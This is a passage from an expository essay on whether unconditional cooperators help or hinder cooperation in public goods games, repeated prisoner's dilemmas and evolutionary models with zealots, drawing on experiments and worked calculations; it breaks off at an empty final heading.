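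The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests otherwise, since participants gave more with a steady partner even though the partner's average contribution was the same. A forecast of the average cannot explain that difference, although a steady partner might make people more confident in their forecast. Weber and Murnighan's norm ratings cannot settle the question because they were collected after play.

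Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, raise the possibility that conditional cooperators respond partly to the number they are shown, whatever it represents. They had participants fill in several contribution tables, removing one possible motive at a time. In one table, the groupmates' contributions were copied from strangers' choices, so there was no kindness from groupmates to repay. In another, the groupmates' contributions were random, so they conveyed nothing about what people normally do. In the last, participants saw random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution, and they still gave more when the number was higher.

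By this measure, about two thirds of conditional cooperation came from residual factors such as confusion and anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. About a quarter came from dislike of unequal payoffs and a tenth from conformity, while reciprocity played almost no part. Conformity includes both following a norm and copying others because they may know best, so norms could account for less than a tenth. If these proportions hold in repeated games, steady contributors may raise others' contributions partly by giving them a higher number to anchor on. But the experiment used an MPCR of 0.75 and a single decision per table, and norms may need several rounds with the same people to develop.

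A direct test would have people fill in a contribution table before and after several rounds, in groups with and without a steady contributor. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) already collected tables and ordinary contributions from the same people, in games with different MPCRs. If the steady contributor changes only what people expect others to give, ordinary contributions should rise while the tables stay the same. If people come to think that they ought to give more, the table entries should rise too.

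Another test is to replace the steady contributor with a fourth conditional cooperator. Suppose this happens in the worked example when everyone else is giving 10 tokens, and the replacement also starts at 10. If the steady contributor had changed only what the others expected, contributions would fall to 7.5 in the next round and below 1 within nine rounds. If the steady contributor had taught the others to match in full, contributions would stay at 10. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, moving participants to new groups, and found that those who had met a steady contributor still gave more. But those participants may also have expected more from strangers, so an experimenter would have to ask them, before their first choice in the new group, what they expected others to give.

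## Do they give selfish players a reason to cooperate?

A selfish player gains nothing in later rounds by cooperating with a partner who will cooperate regardless. The main theories of why selfish people cooperate in repeated games therefore rely on partners who would retaliate against defection. Adding unconditional cooperators can give selfish players less reason to cooperate.

### The trouble with a known last round

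Suppose two selfish players know they will play exactly ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the tenth round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so both defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player earns 10 points, when both could have earned 30 by cooperating in every round.

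*Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments with Random and Finite Stopping Rules* notes that backward induction also rules out contributions in a public goods game with a known ending, though real players contribute at first.

The argument holds only if both players are selfish, each is certain that the other is selfish, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed how much a little doubt can change the outcome.

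### A small chance of tit-for-tat

In the main model, Ben thinks there is a small probability δ that Ann can only play tit-for-tat, but she is in fact selfish. If she defects after Ben has cooperated, he learns that she isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both of them defect for the rest of the game. Ann gains in one round and loses in all the later ones, so as long as plenty of rounds remain, she does better to keep playing tit-for-tat.

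Ben can cooperate until Ann defects, and defect from then on. If she really is a tit-for-tat player, he gets mutual cooperation in every round. If she isn't, he is exploited once at most. Kreps and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets a, and the cooperator gets b, which is negative. With n rounds left, Ben can therefore expect at least

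δn + b

On this scale, the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a = 2 and b = −0.5. If δ is 0.1 and 50 rounds remain, Ben's expected payoff is at least 4.5, compared with 0 from mutual defection.

Kreps and colleagues prove that neither player defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain, leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on. For these payoffs, a 10 percent chance of tit-for-tat confines defection to the last 63 rounds, and a 1 percent chance to the last 603. The length of the game makes no difference to these numbers, so in a game of 1,000 rounds a 10 percent chance secures at least 937 rounds of cooperation. The true number of rounds with defection may be much smaller. In an example where the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, though a selfish player would defect only in the last.

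The pretence can work even when Ben knows that Ann is selfish, if Ann isn't sure that he knows. She keeps it up in the hope of fooling him, and he acts as if he were fooled because he gains from it too.

The result depends on what Ben suspects about Ann. In a second model, players may be unsure of each other's payoffs within a single round, so Ben might wonder whether Ann simply likes cooperating. If Ben is known to be selfish, this doubt makes no difference, and selfish players defect throughout. In the last round, an Ann who prefers to cooperate whatever Ben does would cooperate, and a selfish Ann would defect. Ben cannot influence either choice, so backward induction works as before.

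Two selfish players can end up cooperating if each thinks the other might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator, though they may still defect throughout. But someone who enjoys cooperating only when their partner does too is a conditional cooperator. Ann would gain nothing by persuading Ben that she cooperates unconditionally, because he would then defect in every round.

### Mixing in partners who never retaliate

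Now suppose that a selfish player has two rounds left with a partner who has cooperated so far. The partner is an unconditional cooperator with probability p, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. Defecting in the last round is best in either case, so the player has only the current round to decide:

| Plan | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
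| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10p + 6(1 − p) |

Cooperating first gains the player 2 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat and loses 2 if the partner is an unconditional cooperator. It is therefore worthwhile only if p, the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, is at most one half. For other payoffs, the limit is (R − P) / (T − P).

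A partner who will defect in both rounds no matter what discourages cooperation less. Cooperating in the first round with such a partner earns a total of 1 point instead of 2, a loss of 1. In this decision, a given chance of meeting an unconditional cooperator weakens the incentive to cooperate twice as much as the same chance of meeting a committed defector.

In a longer game, a selfish player can also run a test by defecting once and then cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, these two rounds bring 5 and 0 points instead of 3 and 3, and then cooperation resumes, so the test costs only 1 point. If the partner turns out to be an unconditional cooperator, the player can defect in all the remaining rounds. With n rounds left (three or more), that gains 2n − 4 points, and the test is worthwhile if

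p > 1 / (2n − 3)

For an early defection to be worthwhile, p has to exceed one third with three rounds left, one seventh with five, and one seventeenth, or about 6 percent, with ten. The longer the game, the fewer unconditional cooperators it takes to tempt a selfish player into defecting early. Some participants in Lave's experiment in effect ran this test, and began to defect steadily once they found that nothing provoked their partner.

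If the other partners play grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, a single defection ends cooperation for good, so a selfish player risks losing much more by testing a partner. The limit on p stays at one half however long the game is. In either case, unconditional cooperators depend on the conditional ones for protection, because selfish players who cannot tell them apart and fear retaliation will cooperate with both. But each additional unconditional cooperator makes retaliation less likely.

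Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, model a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which conditional cooperators may cooperate in the first round to encourage their partner to cooperate in the second. This motive "becomes unimportant if there are too many committed cooperators", so they assume that the share of committed cooperators is no larger than the square of the share of people who would cooperate in a single game. If half of the population would cooperate in a single game, at most a quarter can be committed. They chose this limit to make their results hold, and it is not an estimate of where the incentive disappears.

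*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) replaces the usual definition of equilibrium with one that allows cooperation even without doubt about the partner. Two grim-trigger players can then keep cooperating for H rounds if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three rounds are enough to give a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because a defector earns less once the partner starts to punish. If the partner never punishes, the defector loses nothing, and no number of rounds is enough.

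### Testing the theory with a tit-for-tat computer

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model by varying players' chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player. The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes the experiment's four versions, in which each person made 200 choices. In one, people played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Two others added a chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, 50 percent in one and 0.1 percent in the other. In the fourth, people changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation.

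People cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was 50 percent, and least when partners changed every round. In the three versions with ten-round games, more than 60 percent were cooperating in the first round by the end of the session. Cooperation stayed above 50 percent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 percent in the last. Selfish people would behave roughly this way if they protected a reputation while it could still benefit them.

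The 0.1 percent chance had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already suspected that some human partners would reciprocate. Andreoni and Miller found this suspicion justified, since some people kept cooperating through 200 single rounds with changing partners. They call these people "altruistic types", though some may have been conditional cooperators.

Beliefs alone may not explain the effect of the 50 percent chance. Half of the partners in that version really did play tit-for-tat, so people also experienced more lasting cooperation and more defections that met with an immediate response. None of the four versions included a computer that always cooperated. The theory predicts that if half of the partners had been such computers, selfish players would have cooperated less than they did with a tit-for-tat computer, and quite possibly less than with no computer at all.

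Other experiments give the reputation model mixed support. Embrey and colleagues report that Cooper and colleagues (1996) found more cooperation in ten-round games than in single ones, but too much in the single ones for reputation to explain all of it. Cox and colleagues (2015) had players take turns and showed the first mover how the second had behaved in an earlier experiment. In the model, cooperation depends on doubt about the other player. Seeing this history should have removed that doubt, yet people cooperated more. Cox and colleagues suggest that players decide in advance how long to play tit-for-tat before switching to defection, without thinking through how a rational partner would respond.

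### Twenty days of ten-round games

If some selfish players plan to defect in the last of ten rounds, others may learn to defect in the ninth, then the eighth, and so on. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker saw signs of this in 1986. The average round in which their participants intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In two of Andreoni and Miller's versions, however, the first defection came later as people gained experience. Neither experiment was long enough to show where the process would end.

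In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people from Mechanical Turk played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 consecutive weekdays. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, and partners changed at random after each game. Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, and then the pattern settled. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout.

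Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call "resilient cooperators". These players followed grim trigger in at least 80 percent of their games once play had settled, so their cooperation was conditional despite the name. They stopped cooperating once a partner defected, but began the next game by cooperating again. They resisted the temptation to defect first, even after many earlier partners had done so. Consistent with this, 38 players said in an exit survey that they had kept cooperating as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36.

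The researchers assigned each player either to grim trigger or to one of ten rules for defecting from a particular round onwards. They had no rule for always cooperating. An unconditional cooperator would have looked like a grim-trigger player in any game where the partner waited until the last round to defect. If the partner defected earlier, they would have kept cooperating and fitted none of the rules. By the seventh day, less than 1 percent of play fitted none of the rules, so unconditional cooperators must have been very rare, if there were any.

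From the second day on, the 36 resilient players earned significantly less than the others, even though grim trigger meant they could be exploited in only one round per game.

To see why defection stopped moving to earlier rounds, suppose that 40 percent of players use grim trigger and the other 60 percent are selfish and plan to defect from round 7. Someone who defects from round 6 averages 44 points per game. Someone who waits until round 10 gets 40 points against a selfish partner and 52 against a grim-trigger player, an average of 44.8. Waiting now earns more, so some selfish players will go back to it.

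If the 40 percent were unconditional cooperators, waiting until round 10 to defect would earn 52 points against them, but defecting from the start would earn 70. Selfish players would have a reason to defect early in every game and no incentive to wait. Mao and colleagues simulated selfish players who learn from experience and found that cooperation survived if more than about 10 percent of the population were resilient cooperators. Below that, it unravelled back to the first round. If unconditional cooperators replaced the resilient ones, it would unravel at any percentage, and only the unconditional cooperators would keep cooperating.

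The experiment probably made cooperation easier than it would be elsewhere. Players knew how long it would last and could guess that they would meet the same people again, and the temptation to defect was smaller than in other studies. Some of the 36 said that cooperating was rational in such a long experiment, so they may have been less committed to it than their choices suggest.

### Selfish members of a group

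Selfish players can have a reason to contribute even when everyone knows they are selfish. In the model in *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2011), some players care only about money, while others, the reciprocators, try to match what the rest of the group gives. When a selfish player contributes, reciprocators give more in later rounds, and each one's increase encourages the others to give more. A contribution earns back more when more rounds remain, so selfish players give early and stop before the end. The reciprocators' contributions then decline too.

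In the simplest version, reciprocators give exactly the average of everything the others have given so far, including what they expect in the current round. With four players, ten rounds and an MPCR of 0.4, a selfish player loses 0.6 on each token and contributes as long as the others' later responses return more than that. The following figures come from applying Ambrus and Pathak's formula to different groups, with an endowment of 20 tokens and with unconditional cooperators added to their model:

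| The selfish player's groupmates | Later return on a token given in round 1 | Selfish player gives 20 in | Group's average contribution per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reciprocators | 1.91 | Rounds 1 to 3 | 13.9 |
| Two reciprocators, one unconditional cooperator | 0.77 | Round 1 | 12.4 |
| Two reciprocators, one more selfish player | 0.77 | Round 1 | 4.9 |
| One reciprocator, two unconditional cooperators | 0.26 | No round | 13.3 |

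The selfish player's incentive to cooperate depends on how many groupmates respond to what they give, so an unconditional cooperator adds no more to it than a second selfish player would. Replacing a selfish player with an unconditional cooperator still raises the group's average contribution from 4.9 to 12.4 tokens, through the cooperator's own giving and the reciprocators' response to it. Replacing a reciprocator with an unconditional cooperator lowers the average from 13.9 to 12.4, even though the cooperator gives 20 tokens in every round, because the selfish player stops contributing two rounds earlier and the reciprocators then give less too.

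This drop depends on the assumption that reciprocators fully match what others contribute. Among real conditional cooperators, contributions decay even without selfish players, so replacing a conditional cooperator with a steady contributor could slow the decline.

Ambrus and Pathak also ran experiments in Boston with the same MPCR and group size. After ten rounds together, groups played another ten. In the second of these new rounds, people gave 0.73 tokens more for each extra token the others had given on average in the first. One member's extra token raises that average by a third of a token for each of the three groupmates, so together they give 0.73 tokens more. The giver gets back about 0.29 tokens, less than half of the cost. A selfish player would need further increases in later rounds to come out ahead. These probably occur, but the researchers could not measure them reliably because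 everyone's later contributions influence everyone else's.

In another part of the study, participants first played a gift-exchange game that showed who returned favours. The researchers then formed groups with either one or three of the most reciprocal people, filled the other places with the most selfish, and showed everyone how their groupmates had behaved. Selfish players gave an average of 7.18 tokens in groups with three reciprocators and 4.83 in groups with one. Their last contribution came in round 5.2 on average, compared with 7.4 for reciprocators.

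The model predicts those differences, but people who never returned a favour in a short game are not necessarily purely selfish. Some of the 7.18 tokens may have been given just to match generous groupmates. Replacing one of the three reciprocators with a player known to give 20 tokens every time would help separate the two motives. Someone who matches the group should give at least as much as before, while someone who gave to encourage the others' future contributions should stop sooner.

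## Can cooperation spread by copying from a few who never defect?

In evolutionary models, players copy one another instead of planning ahead. In some of these models, a few zealots, who never stop cooperating, convert everyone else. This happens only if players often copy others who earn less than they do, and real people seem to copy lower earners less readily than this result requires.

### Masuda's model

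Masuda models a very large population. In each generation, everyone plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with everyone else. The payoffs are R = 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting on a cooperator, S = 0 for cooperating with a defector, and P = 0 for mutual defection. There are y zealots for every ordinary player, so y = 0.1 means one zealot for every ten ordinary players, or about 9 percent of the population.

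At the end of each generation, one randomly chosen player reconsiders. An ordinary player picks somebody from the whole population, zealots included, and adopts that person's strategy. The chance of picking a particular person is proportional to that person's fitness:

fitness = 1 − w + w × average payoff

The selection strength w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0, everyone has the same fitness and players copy at random. At w = 1, they are twice as likely to copy someone who earns twice as much.

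Let x be the share of ordinary players who cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then (x + y) / (1 + y). That is also a cooperator's average payoff, and a defector earns T times as much. Cooperation gains a player when an ordinary defector copies one of the x + y cooperators, and loses one when an ordinary cooperator copies one of the 1 − x defectors. The gains exceed the losses if

(x + y) × fitness of a cooperator > x × fitness of a defector

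The zealots count only on the left, because ordinary players can copy them but they never copy anyone.

Now suppose that nearly all the ordinary players cooperate. Cooperators earn about 1 and have a fitness of 1. The few defectors earn T and have a fitness of 1 + w(T − 1). With x close to 1, the inequality becomes 1 + y > 1 + w(T − 1). Masuda shows that cooperation also grows from every lower level when this holds, and that the borderline case works too, so the whole population ends up cooperating if

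T ≤ 1 + y/w

If T is higher, the population settles at the level where gains and losses balance. Under strong selection (w = 1), a defector's fitness is T times a cooperator's, so the balance requires x + y = Tx, which gives

x = y / (T − 1)

For other values of w, the solution is

x = [wy(2 − T) + √(w²y²(T − 2)² + 4w(T − 1)y(1 + y − w))] / [2w(T − 1)]

With one zealot for every ten ordinary players, these formulas give the following shares of cooperators among the ordinary players:

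| T | w = 0.1 | w = 1/3 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 73% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 48% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 38% | 7% |

Weak selection therefore produces full cooperation up to T = 2, and strong selection only up to T = 1.1. The number of zealots matters just as much. With one zealot for every hundred ordinary players and T = 1.5, cooperation falls to 43 percent under weak selection and 2 percent under strong selection.

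The result doesn't depend on how many players cooperate at the start. In models where players conform to the majority, cooperation usually spreads only if most of them already cooperate, but here it can grow from the zealots alone. The outcome also hardly changed when Masuda let the zealots follow the ordinary copying rule one time in ten.

### Why players copy people who earn less

Suppose all the ordinary players begin as defectors, with y = 0.1 and T = 1.5. The zealots then earn a third less than the defectors. If players copied at random, they would pick a zealot 9.1 percent of the time. Under weak selection the rate is 9.05 percent, because the difference in earnings barely affects fitness, and under strong selection it is 6.25 percent. In both cases some defectors start to cooperate, and at first there are no ordinary cooperators who could switch back.

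As cooperation spreads, more of the converts switch back to defecting. The zealots never defect, however little they earn, so other players keep copying them. Full cooperation is possible when this steady supply of new converts outweighs the defectors' advantage from earning more.

One objection is that assuming weak selection means assuming much of the conclusion. At w = 0, payoffs have no influence, and Masuda's model is the same as the voting models that inspired it. A single zealot per thousand players would eventually bring about full cooperation at any value of T, but zealots who always defected would spread defection just as successfully, and zealots for any pointless habit would spread that habit too. The closer w is to zero, the more the outcome depends on the zealots' stubbornness rather than on anything specific to cooperation.

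Nakajima and Masuda (2013) prove a general version of this in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*. In any game between two strategies, the zealots' strategy takes over quickly if selection is weak enough, whatever the payoffs.

Masuda replies that w = 0.1 is not unrealistically weak. At T = 2, it makes the highest possible fitness 22 percent greater than the lowest. The highest is more than twice the lowest only if w exceeds 1/3, and even at w = 1/3 nearly half of the ordinary players cooperate. Masuda also cites experimental evidence that people fail to copy the highest earner about 30 percent of the time.

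### How people copy in experiments

That evidence comes from Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 biology students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. Each round, every student chose one action to use against all four neighbours, and could compare earnings with them afterwards. Each game paid 40 cents for defecting on a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. In 15 of the 25 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds.

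At first, 38 percent of choices in those 15 groups did not fit the rule "do what the highest earner in your neighbourhood did". That share then shrank by about 4 percent of its value per round, which would bring it to 15 percent by the last round. People's choices therefore came closer to strong selection as they gained experience.

Traulsen and colleagues also estimated selection strength directly, using a rule in which a player compares earnings with one neighbour and switches to that neighbour's strategy with probability

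1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings))

They estimated β at 1.20, with a margin of 0.25. They concluded that people do not simply adopt whatever earns more, and that β is nevertheless "so high" that results derived for weak selection may not always apply. Masuda acknowledges that the experiment is evidence against very weak selection.

This estimate allows a rough calculation of how much cooperation zealots would produce. In the students' game, a defector always earned 40 cents more than a cooperator with the same neighbours would have. At β = 1.20, with earnings in euros, a player is about 1.62 times as likely to switch to a strategy that earns 40 cents more as to one that earns 40 cents less. In a large mixed population, cooperation settles where (x + y) / x = 1.62, where x is the share of ordinary players who cooperate and y is the number of zealots per ordinary player. With one zealot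 for every ten ordinary players, 16 percent of the ordinary players cooperate, or between 13 and 22 percent given the margin of error. Full cooperation would require 62 zealots for every hundred ordinary players. Masuda's formula with w = 0.1 predicts full cooperation with one zealot for every ten, even when T is much higher than in this game.

This calculation leaves out people who switched for no apparent reason. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time, and cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 percent of the time. Neither group could have switched by copying a neighbour. In Masuda's model, someone who ignores the highest earner copies somebody else, who may be a zealot. But many of the students who ignored the highest earner were evidently experimenting, and they would have done so just as often without any zealots.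 The 30 percent that Masuda cites is therefore weak evidence that people copy cooperators who earn less.

Cooperation began at about 70 percent and tended to fall over the rounds. Even when all their neighbours had cooperated, students cooperated less than half the time.

Some of the apparent copying may be coincidence. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports that more than 70 percent of actions in a similar experiment were consistent with copying the highest earner, but warns that chance can look like imitation when there are only two actions to choose from. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found about 75 percent and noted that the highest earner in a neighbourhood is nearly always a defector. Anyone who defects for any reason therefore seems to be copying the highest earner.

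A better test is to hide other people's earnings from some participants. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 participants in Brussels play 50 rounds on a grid like the one Traulsen and colleagues used. Eighty saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the actions. In both groups, cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 30 percent in roughly ten rounds. Participants who could see earnings were more likely to switch to the action of a neighbour who had earned more, especially when the gap was large. Seeing earnings also lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28 percent, but this estimate is less certain than reported because the analysis treats 7,200 choices by 144 people as independent.

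Zealots should therefore have more influence when nobody can see how little they earn. But hiding earnings did not stop the decline in cooperation, so copying high earners cannot be the only reason people turn to defection. Conditional cooperation is a plausible alternative, and it would also give zealots some influence, though through a different mechanism from the one Masuda models. Masuda intended the model partly to explain the cascades that Fowler and Christakis reported, but the laboratory evidence for those cascades is weak.

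### How long a takeover takes

Masuda's population is infinite, so chance plays no part. In the finite version by Nakajima and Masuda, there are N ordinary players and a fixed number of zealots, and all the ordinary players eventually cooperate. Even when they all defect, one of them can still copy a zealot, but once they all cooperate, no defector is left to copy, so nobody can switch back. A single zealot guarantees this at any value of T, and the only open question is how long it takes.

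Let m be the number of zealots per ordinary player. If T is below 1 + m/w, the same condition as before, the average number of individual updates before everyone cooperates grows in proportion to N ln N. Each update involves one player, so the average number of updates per player grows in proportion to ln N. Going from 100 players to 1,000 therefore increases the updates per player by only about half.

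If T is above 1 + m/w, the number of updates needed for cooperation to take over grows in proportion to √N × e^(γN), where γ is a positive number that depends on the payoffs and the share of zealots. For T = 1.5, w = 1 and m = 0.1, their method gives γ = 0.18. Doubling the number of ordinary players from 100 to 200 then makes the takeover nearly 50 million times slower. Until the takeover, the share of cooperators stays close to the 20 percent that Masuda's formula gives for an infinite population. In any sizeable group, the guarantee that cooperation will eventually win has no practical value unless the condition for full cooperation also holds.

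The outcome also depends on how influence grows with numbers. In these models it grows proportionally, so twice as many cooperators have twice the influence. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) examines other possibilities in models of opinion formation and evolutionary games. If influence grows less than proportionally, a small minority has more than its share, which makes consensus unstable. Consensus can be stable if influence grows more than proportionally. People might then ignore a lone zealot and cooperate only when several others do, which would help a population of defectors persist.

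### Helping only those who cooperate

*Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators* (Mobilia, 2012) adds a different kind of committed player, called a "facilitator", whom nobody copies. Facilitators cooperate with cooperators but do nothing for defectors, so they are not unconditional cooperators.

In Mobilia's game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b. Let z be the share of facilitators in the population and x the share of ordinary cooperators. Ignoring the fact that players don't meet themselves, the average payoffs are

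cooperator: b(x + z) − c

defector: bx

Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors whenever z is greater than c/b. If a cooperator gives up a tenth of what the other player gains, facilitators have to make up more than a tenth of the population. Above that share, there is no dilemma, because cooperators earn more however many others defect. If facilitators helped defectors as well, both payoffs would rise by bz and defectors would still earn c more than cooperators.

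Chance still matters in a finite population. Mobilia's formula can be applied to 200 players when half of the ordinary ones cooperate at the start and the cost of cooperating is a tenth of the benefit. Without facilitators, cooperation then has a 0.003 percent chance of taking over. The chance rises to 9 percent if facilitators make up 8 percent of the population, and to 80 percent if they make up 12 percent. Facilitators also make cooperators and defectors coexist for longer before one side wins.

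Nakajima and Masuda point out that, in their own game at w = 1, cooperation is safe against a few defectors if T is less than 1 + m, and that the same condition would apply if facilitators replaced the zealots. Zealots help by giving players m extra cooperators to copy, while facilitators help by adding m to what cooperators earn. But selfish players who worked out their best move would respond only to the facilitators.

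Committed tit-for-tat players can have much the same effect. *Impact of Committed Minorities* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) simulated thousands of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which ordinary players could always cooperate, always defect or use an "extortion" strategy. An extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, while taking a larger share of the gains. The researchers then added committed players, who never changed strategy.

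In the main simulations, ordinary players copied only those who earned more than they did. With b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, cooperation died out until about 9 percent of the population was committed to tit-for-tat, and then it took over completely. The threshold was about 12.5 percent when the committed players were extortioners who gained 1.5 times as much as their partners.

Mobilia's reasoning explains both thresholds. In the long run, a defector gets nothing from a tit-for-tat player, while a cooperator gets the full benefit of cooperation, so tit-for-tat players act as facilitators. Cooperators do better than defectors when the share of tit-for-tat players exceeds c/b, which is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1 percent. Extortioners give cooperators less, so the same calculation with the payoffs He and colleagues used gives a higher threshold, 12.7 percent.

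Unconditional cooperators had no such effect under strong selection when everyone played everyone. They always earn less than defectors, so a defector who copies only higher earners never copies them. When players copied at random, the results reversed, and unconditional cooperators brought about full cooperation while committed extortioners only spread extortion. According to He and colleagues, *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) also found that zealots need weak selection to spread cooperation in a well-mixed one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

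He and colleagues found similar patterns when players interacted only with their neighbours in a network. In a scale-free network, where a few players have very many neighbours, unconditional cooperators succeeded under strong selection too. But on a square grid with a low temptation to defect, cooperation declined once more than about 38 percent of the population was committed to tit-for-tat or extortion. In a similar simulation, large numbers of extortioners cut some of the remaining players off from cooperators they might have copied.

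### When some players never cooperate

In Masuda's model, the only stubborn players, or zealots, are cooperators. Shela and Arefin, in *Social viscosity with zealots*, also consider zealots who always defect. They add both kinds to models of five standard mechanisms for cooperation: direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity (through reputation), kin selection, group selection and network structure. Zealous cooperators either moved these populations towards full cooperation or destabilised them. Zealous defectors stabilised a mixture of strategies under direct and indirect reciprocity. Under the other three mechanisms, they led to either coexistence or full defection.

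Adding zealous defectors to Masuda's own equation shows how fragile the original result is. Take the favourable case of weak selection (w = 0.1), T = 1.5 and one zealous cooperator for every ten ordinary players, where everyone ends up cooperating. The equation then gives:

| Zealous defectors per 100 ordinary players | Ordinary players who cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 46% |
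| 30 | 24% |

Even if players copied each other purely at random, the share of ordinary players who cooperate would only match the share of cooperators among stubborn players, those who never change what they do. Real groups probably contain more stubborn defectors than stubborn cooperators, since the one-shot Zurich experiment of 2001 had many free riders and no full unconditional cooperators. Some of those free riders might have started cooperating after watching others do so, but unless nearly all of them would have, copying alone would leave most people defecting.

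## When do more unconditional cooperators make others contribute less?

Unconditional cooperators can discourage selfish players from contributing by making further contributions less necessary. This can happen in games where the value of one person's contribution depends on how many others contribute, but not in the linear public goods game, where giving costs the same whatever the others do.

### The stag hunt and the snowdrift game

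In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter therefore does best by doing what the other does.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on a road blocked by snow. Each wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's. Biologists call a game with this structure hawk-dove. In their version, two animals compete for food, and each does best by fighting an opponent who will back down and backing down from one who will fight.

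*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, by Alessio Cardillo and Naoki Masuda, compares these games with the prisoner's dilemma by setting R = 1 and P = 0 in all of them. If a share q of the people a player meets cooperate, the player's average gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

q(1 − T) + (1 − q)S

Unconditional cooperators raise q. Three sets of payoffs show what that does to the gain:

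| Game | T | S | Gain if nobody else cooperates | Gain if everybody else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Snowdrift | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Unconditional cooperators therefore make cooperation more attractive in the stag hunt and less attractive in the snowdrift game. With these payoffs, they make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

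### When players copy one another

Cardillo and Masuda simulated 10,000 players who copied one another, with a selection strength (β) of 10, and included some "zealots" who always cooperated. In the hawk-dove game, cooperation among the ordinary players fell as the number of zealots rose. Zealots had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, almost no ordinary players cooperated until zealots made up about 15 percent of the population, and above that level all the ordinary players did.

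Weaker selection changes these results. In the equation that Cardillo and Masuda derive for an infinite population, cooperation grows when

(x + y) × e^(β × gain) > x

where x is the share of ordinary players who cooperate and y is the number of zealots per ordinary player. The table applies this equation to the three sets of payoffs above. It shows the percentage of ordinary players who end up cooperating if hardly any do at first.

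| Zealots per 100 ordinary players | Stag hunt, β = 1 | Stag hunt, β = 10 | Prisoner's dilemma, β = 1 | Prisoner's dilemma, β = 10 | Snowdrift, β = 1 | Snowdrift, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.1 | 62 | 47 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 0.3 | 91 | 38 |

In the snowdrift game, unconditional cooperators give others an example to copy but also make defecting more profitable. Cooperation rises at β = 1, where the example has the larger effect, and falls at β = 10, where the higher payoff from defecting does.

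The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues gives some idea of which value is more realistic. On this scale, the students played a game with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, and the estimated selection strength is 0.96. If people in a snowdrift game copied others as those students seemed to, zealots would raise cooperation. But many of the students switched strategies for no apparent reason, and people who think about their incentives may respond quite differently from people who copy.

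The tipping point also depends on β and the copying rule, so 15 percent is not a general figure. For an infinite population, Cardillo and Masuda calculated a tipping point of about 40 zealots per 100 ordinary players when β is 10 and about 8 when β is 1, but found no tipping point when β is 100. Under another copying rule, they found a tipping point at about 30 per 100 in all three games, whether selection was strong or weak. Masuda's earlier condition for full cooperation, T ≤ 1 + y/w, also came from a different copying rule.

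### When players work out their best move

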